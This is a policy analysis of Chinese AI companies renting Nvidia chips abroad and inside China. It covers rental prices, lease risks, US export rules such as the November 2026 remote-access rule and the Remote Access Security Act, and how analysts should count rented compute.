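A Chinese developer that doesn't rent a B300 abroad has to find one inside China, where it costs much more than in the United States. Bloomberg saw financing documents describing an August 2026 deal in which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

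Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner, Lingmeixin, which describes itself as a drone distributor. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. The documents are therefore better evidence of prices than of what Moonshot uses.

Stan gives 432 million yuan ($64.8 million) as the value of the rental, but The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* gives it as the value of the servers. The Standard's reading fits the figures better. The total is about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg puts at roughly 350% above the American rate. That implies about $450,000 per server in the United States, or $56,000 per chip if each server has eight. This is a plausible purchase price, since Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip for its slightly older racks.

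At $2 million per server, a chip in Qingyang costs about $250,000. That would rent a B300 for 3.7 years at the October index price of $7.72 an hour, while $56,000 would rent one for ten months. Renting is therefore cheap compared with buying restricted chips inside China, though expensive compared with buying at American prices. The rental price also normally covers electricity, the building and maintenance, which a server's buyer pays for separately.

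Chinese tenants have to accept worse contract terms than other customers. Moonshot had agreed to pay about 50% upfront for B300 capacity in Indonesia, where 15% is typical, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). On a contract of $150 million, that is about $75 million instead of $22.5 million. Moonshot dropped the deal after BIS announced the November rule, according to two people cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

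A large prepayment ties up cash and exposes the tenant to a loss if the rental ends early, so it limits how many chips a start-up can afford to rent. But it does not make a running chip less useful. Analysts should allow for prepayments when they forecast how much Chinese companies will rent, but should not lower their count of capacity already in use.

### What the host can see

A tenant also has to load its model's weights, the parameters that make up the model, onto the host's machines. A dishonest host could try to copy the weights, the training data and users' questions. Encryption reduces the risk, but the tenant still depends on hardware that the host controls.

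Moonshot has little to lose from the theft of K3, because it published the model for download. Many of Alibaba's Qwen models are also freely available. Theft is a greater danger for a model that a company keeps secret or has not yet released, such as K4. Renting inside China doesn't remove that danger for Moonshot, because Alibaba, reportedly its main supplier, makes a competing model. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly willing to train their latest models in foreign-owned data centres, so the risk has not deterred the largest developers.

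### A discount for each use

A single discount on all rented chips would be hard to defend. The table compares a chip that a Chinese company rents abroad with an identical one that it owns in China, ignoring the risk that the rental is cut off. The values are rough judgements because nobody has published measurements.

| Use | Value of the rented chip | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training on public data at one large site | Close to 100% | The chips are next to each other |
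| Training on Chinese clients' private data | Close to zero | The data generally has to stay in China |
| Inference for users outside China | 100% or more | The chips can be closer to the users |
| Inference for users in China | Anywhere from zero to nearly 100% | It depends on how much personal data the requests contain |

Even where the value is low, a company may lose nothing, because it can choose which work to send abroad. It can keep private data on its chips in China and use rented ones to train on public data or serve foreign customers. ChinaTalk estimates that 64% of the compute available to China is inside the country, so the data rules would make the national total less useful only if more than 64% of the work had to stay there. Individual companies, especially start-ups that own few chips, could reach their limit sooner.

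The Qingyang documents may be evidence of such a limit. If they are accurate, a developer was willing to use chips in China that cost several times the American price, even though it could still legally rent chips abroad. It may have had work that could not leave the country, or it may have been unable to find enough chips elsewhere.

Counting rented chips at full value is a reasonable starting point for a total that covers all uses. Counting each rented chip as 80% of an owned one would lower ChinaTalk's total from 2.84 million to 2.64 million H100e, or by 7%. The uncertainty about how many chips Chinese companies rent matters more, since ChinaTalk's low and high rental estimates would put the total between 2.4 million and 3.6 million. For a narrower question, such as how many people in China the country's companies can serve, an analyst should count rented chips at much less than full value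 or show them separately.

To set the discount properly, analysts would need records of the same training job on identical chips in China and abroad, including the time lost to breakdowns and moving data. They would also need to know how much of each tenant's work involves data that cannot leave China. In the meantime, rental prices could help, and the H200 is the best chip to compare because some have entered China legally. If developers consistently paid more per hour for an H200 in China than in Malaysia, the difference left after allowing for scarcity and operating costs would indicate how much they value having the chip at home.

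## Whether the access can be cut off

Some people would give rented chips less weight because the tenant can lose access to them. The US government could cut off a Chinese company's access to chips it rents in Malaysia, but not to chips it owns in Beijing. The risk is real, since by early December 2026 Oracle had reportedly cancelled Tencent's lease, Moonshot had dropped a deal in Indonesia, and large providers had until mid-February to get American licences for their Chinese tenants. Whether this justifies a lower count depends on how quickly someone could end a rental and what the tenant would have gained by then.

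### The provider and Nvidia

The provider can act fastest because it controls the tenant's account and could block it within minutes. It normally doesn't want to, because it would lose the rent and might owe damages. But Oracle reportedly gave up a $7 billion lease after American officials raised concerns, before any rule on remote access existed. Informal pressure can work faster than law, at least on a large American company with other business before the government.

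Nvidia's leverage over cloud providers comes mainly from its ability to refuse them future chip sales. Its cloud partners in every region reportedly must sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's sales and regional teams gave the instruction verbally, and it applies to new leases but not existing ones. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the requirement, which the Financial Times first reported. CNBC separately reported that Nvidia would refuse to sell to customers that rent more than 50% of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but they describe nearly the same limit.

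The limit applies to the share of a provider's business that is Chinese, so a provider with 10,000 chips could rent up to 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, and one with a million could rent out 490,000. Nscale, which reportedly earned nearly 75% of its 2025 sales from ByteDance, would have to find many other customers before it could sign new Chinese leases. Oracle could probably host a very large Chinese tenant and stay within the limit. The rule may therefore push Chinese companies towards the biggest American providers, which the US government can influence most easily.

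### The host country

A host government could stop a data centre at once by cutting off its electricity, but that would hurt its own industry. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate Southeast Asia's rental market. If Malaysia expelled them, operators and their lenders would have to find new tenants for a lot of expensive capacity.

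The United States can penalise host countries that do nothing about evasion. Under the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate it and may respond with import restrictions or by adding organisations to the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA. A host country that depends on exports to the United States may decide to enforce the rule itself.

Lenders can block new clusters by withholding finance, though they can't switch off running ones. On 25 November Bloomberg reported that banks and funds had slowed or paused financing for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. In a summary of that report, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, Faisal (2026) writes that four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. None of the four had been reported cancelled.

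### American powers before November 2026

BIS has long had power over exports of chips to foreign data centres. When a shipment needs a licence, BIS can attach conditions, such as a ban on serving certain customers. But a Malaysian or Indonesian company did not need a licence for most of the chips it bought, so BIS could not attach such conditions to those sales.

BIS has even less power over a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas, because nobody exports anything. The Entity List doesn't help, since it restricts only the supply of goods, software and technology to the listed company. That is how iFlytek could rent A100s while on the list, as its employees described. But Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) points out that remote access to controlled technology can itself count as an export, and that Americans who support certain activities may need a licence from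 BIS or the Treasury.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last days in January 2025, would have given BIS much more control over foreign data centres. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with terms that depended on a country's tier. Each customer could have received up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence, according to the National Law Review. Data centres that wanted more could have applied for advance approval. The rule would also have restricted exports of the weights of some unpublished AI models.

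American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS kept it in its regulations until the November 2026 rule removed most of it, including the control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster explains.

In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS also warned chip suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train an AI model for a company headquartered in China, and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. In related guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site can run several thousand H100s, so BIS was concentrating on much larger sites than it does now.

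This guidance was poorly suited to ending rentals. A supplier rarely knows what its cloud customer's clients will do with a finished model, and a Chinese developer has no reason to disclose a military purpose. ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly continued to train abroad after BIS published the guidance.

### How the November rule can end a rental

The November rule drops the need for a military purpose. It also covers work done on a Chinese company's behalf. Jones Day writes that using remote access to train or supply models for Chinese entities requires a licence. A Singaporean company therefore couldn't avoid the rule by renting a large cluster in its own name, training a model on it and handing the model to a company in Shanghai.

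BIS can apply the rule to chips that left the United States years ago. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a restricted one as a new transfer that needs its own licence. If Indosat rented its Jakarta racks to a Japanese bank for a year and then to a Chinese start-up, it would need a licence for the second tenant. According to WilmerHale, the rule makes no exception for data centres that American companies operate.

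The rule is less clear about rentals that were already running. Providers that do not get a licence within 90 days will "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule, but WilmerHale notes that the text does not specify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. The main penalty for a foreign operator may therefore be losing access to new American chips. That is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand, but less of one to a company that already has all the chips it wants and expects to recover its investment from a single Chinese tenant.

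BIS also says that companies should report themselves if they broke the 2023 rule as BIS now interprets it. An operator whose main tenant was Chinese might therefore prefer to end the lease rather than draw attention to it by applying for a licence.

BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. BIS could approve a rental for a bank's chatbot and refuse one for training a new language model. It could also approve a rental with conditions, such as requiring the tenant to report what it trains. Until BIS publishes some decisions, analysts can't tell whether the rule will end most large rentals or only delay them.

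BIS can move faster than 90 days. The rule lets it notify a company by letter that particular shipments need a licence. It did this for the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia's sales of that chip to China stopped. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes another case, in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. Anthropic shut off access even though it was unclear whether the government's powers covered remote use, and other American companies may do the same.

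The policy could also change again. The BIS announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS can revise the rule afterwards. Policy has shifted quickly before. Within about four months of restricting H20 sales, the administration signalled that it might allow them again.

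### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. The House of Representatives passed its version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that, if the bill became law, BIS could require licences for remote access and penalise companies that went without them.

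RASA would not itself ban Chinese companies from renting chips, although that is its sponsors' aim and press reports often describe it that way. According to Freshfields, the bill doesn't specify which countries, chips or uses BIS should restrict, so BIS would have to settle these points in later regulations. Even if the Senate had passed the House bill in January, no existing rental would have immediately become illegal.

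The November rule has already done part of what RASA's supporters wanted, but RASA would also remove most of the doubt about whether BIS has the power to regulate computing services. It could also cover chips in the United States. Freshfields describes remote access in the bill as a foreign person using an item under American jurisdiction over a network from another location, which seems to include a developer in Shanghai using a chip in Texas.

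The Senate version, S. 3519, is narrower. It covers only users from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, and only infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents the machines and runs its own software on them. IAPS argues that this would leave an obvious gap. A Chinese company could instead train its model on a managed platform, where the provider maintains the machines and supplies the training tools. The chips and the finished model could be the same in both cases.

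IAPS wants the Senate to add managed platforms. The House text appears to also cover finished software used over the internet, such as chatbots. That could give BIS power over foreign use of American AI models as well as chips. IAPS sees some benefit in clarifying that power, but warns that a definition this broad could also let the government control ordinary software.

A user-based count needs a similar boundary. Chips belong in the Chinese total when a Chinese company decides what they do, as it does when it trains its own model on a managed platform. A company that only sends questions to an American chatbot doesn't decide this, so the chatbot's chips stay in the American total. The Senate's current definition would be too narrow for a count, and the House's would be too broad.

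The Senate had not voted on RASA by mid-November. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills, but not RASA, to the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, names the three as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and RASA will have to start again if it has not passed by then. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate.

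### Long leases

The Southeast Asian contracts that Tan describes run for five to seven years, and Tencent's cancelled lease with Oracle was reportedly for five. A contract that long covers much of a chip's useful life, so renting looks almost like buying. But few of these contracts are public, so the typical length is uncertain.

A long lease protects the tenant from a provider that finds a better-paying customer. It also protects the tenant from Nvidia's reported limit if the parties signed the lease before Nvidia introduced the limit. But a contract can't override export law. Providers can address this risk in the contract, and banks now want export-control clauses before they will lend, according to Faisal.

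The length of a lease is therefore a poor measure of how long the tenant will have the chips. If there is the same chance *p* each year that access will end, and it ends only at the close of a year, the expected use of an *n*-year lease is:

expected years of use = (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) ÷ *p*

Nobody knows the true value of *p*, so the table shows three possibilities.

| Chance each year that access ends | Five-year lease | Seven-year lease |
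|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 years | 5.2 years |
| 20% | 3.4 years | 4.0 years |
| 40% | 2.3 years | 2.4 years |

If the annual risk of a cutoff is 40%, adding two years to the contract adds only about six weeks of expected use. The tenant can still expect to use the chips for more than two years, which is enough time to train several generations of models.

Chinese companies' reaction to a scandal in November 2026 suggests that they took this risk seriously. On 8 November Jensen Huang said he had been unfaithful to his wife, and the New York Times identified the woman as the former Megaspeed executive alleged to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Three people told Reuters that Chinese AI companies feared the scandal would help RASA pass the Senate, according to The Business Times. Some contacted data-centre operators about reserving Nvidia capacity.

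They had about a week before BIS announced its rule. Reserving chips already running at a large site may have secured access for only the 90 days that existing providers have to get a licence. Reserving chips that had not yet arrived secured even less. Shipments already on their way could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, but most later shipments to Southeast Asian operators need a licence.

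### Arguments for leaving the access open

If Washington tolerated the rentals on purpose, as Tan suspects, one reason may have been that they gave it leverage over Beijing. It could threaten to cut off Chinese developers who rent chips in Malaysia, but not those who own Huawei chips. That leverage is substantial, since an October study by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

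Critics can reply that a threat is useful only while the other side believes it, and that Chinese companies benefit from the chips every day that Washington waits. The threat also weakens as China makes more of its own chips. Tan is right that Washington can carry out a total ban only once, but case-by-case licensing offers a middle option, because BIS can refuse one company's application without refusing the others.

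Rentals could in principle also let American officials see what Chinese developers are doing, because an American cloud company can tell how many chips a tenant uses and for how long. In practice the government knew little about the rentals, and BIS only began to map them in the summer of 2026. If officials want this information, requiring cloud companies to report large rentals would serve them better than either a ban or the old arrangement.

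Closing the legal route may also lead to more smuggling, which is harder to see. Two Reuters sources said traders had begun stockpiling restricted chips because they expected tougher enforcement. Conversely, Tom's Hardware reported that more Chinese companies turned to leasing instead of smuggling and other routes when Nvidia cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half. If a rented chip goes to a customer in Japan instead, China's total falls, but a smuggled replacement would raise it again, and Washington could not cut off access to that chip.

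Asian operators would bear most of the lost revenue from a ban. Nvidia can sell its best chips elsewhere while they are scarce, but a Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US". American cloud companies such as Oracle would lose some large contracts. A ban would also give Chinese developers more reason to write software for Huawei's chips, which could undercut Nvidia's aim of tying foreign developers to American technology.

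### Arguments for closing it

The case for restrictions is that Chinese developers gain more from the chips than the United States gains from renting them out. The companies' reactions support the claim that Chinese developers benefit. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said on an earnings call that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay Tencent's next models. Moonshot warned that losing overseas capacity could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*.

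Both companies could have reasons to exaggerate. Tencent may want an excuse for late models, and Moonshot may hope to persuade officials that the rule harms ordinary businesses. Still, it would be odd for a company to tell investors it had lost something important if the chips had been of little use.

On 17 November, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that the foreign ministry issued a similar warning the same day. Neither statement specified a measure, so how much the countermeasures would harm the United States is still unknown.

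Chinese companies are already looking for substitutes. Tencent is considering shifting as much as half of its budget for renting and buying Nvidia hardware to domestic suppliers, two people told Reuters. It had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027. Alibaba intends to spend more on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, and ByteDance intends to spend more on chips it designs itself.

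Chinese developers will struggle to replace all the lost compute soon, because Chinese chip factories already can't meet demand. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, has suspended some of their orders. Restricting rentals therefore probably reduces the compute that Chinese developers can use in the short run. The effect over several years is harder to predict, because money that would have gone to Nvidia will help Chinese chipmakers expand.

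### What a tenant keeps

When a lease ends early, the tenant loses the use of the chips but keeps the models it has trained. The tenant could copy a trillion-parameter model, which takes up 2 terabytes, to China in less than half an hour over a 10-gigabit connection. Developers also save copies during training in case a machine fails, so a company that loses its chips halfway through a run can continue from the last copy if it finds other chips.

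The Diffusion Rule was the main American attempt to control AI models as well as chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule removed the control on model weights and a related provision on foreign-made products that could have covered some models trained abroad on American chips. These controls would not have affected models that their developers publish, as Moonshot and DeepSeek do.

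Even a 90-day warning gives a tenant time to do a lot of work. A tenant with 100,000 H100e could use 216 million H100e-hours, which is 77 times what DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and nearly three-quarters of Corvino's estimate for a year of all Chinese training. A tenant that expects to lose its chips could postpone other work and use the whole period to finish its most important model.

The tenant would find it harder to replace the chips it uses to serve its users. A trained model has little commercial value without chips to run it, and a company that served customers in Indonesia from a rented cluster in Johor would have to serve them from China or stop. Suddenly losing access therefore does less damage to a developer that has just finished training a model than to one that is using rented chips to serve users.

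A count of the compute that China can use today should not be reduced just because access might be cut off later. A chip that ByteDance rents in December 2026 provides its full capacity until the lease ends, even if that is in February, and should be counted until then. If Chinese companies lost all the rentals in ChinaTalk's estimate, the compute available to them would fall from about 2.8 million H100e to 1.8 million. If American companies then rented the same chips, the American total would rise by about 1 million and the gap would widen by about 2 million.

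A forecast has to allow for the chance that the rentals will end. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that BIS will refuse nearly all the licences, which would reduce the total from 2.8 million H100e to 1.8 million. The average is 2.3 million, but neither outcome would produce that number. It would be more useful to publish the two totals as separate scenarios, with the probability of each.

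An estimate of what Chinese developers could do after a complete break in trade between China and the United States should leave out almost all the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It should still include all the models they had trained on foreign chips before the break.
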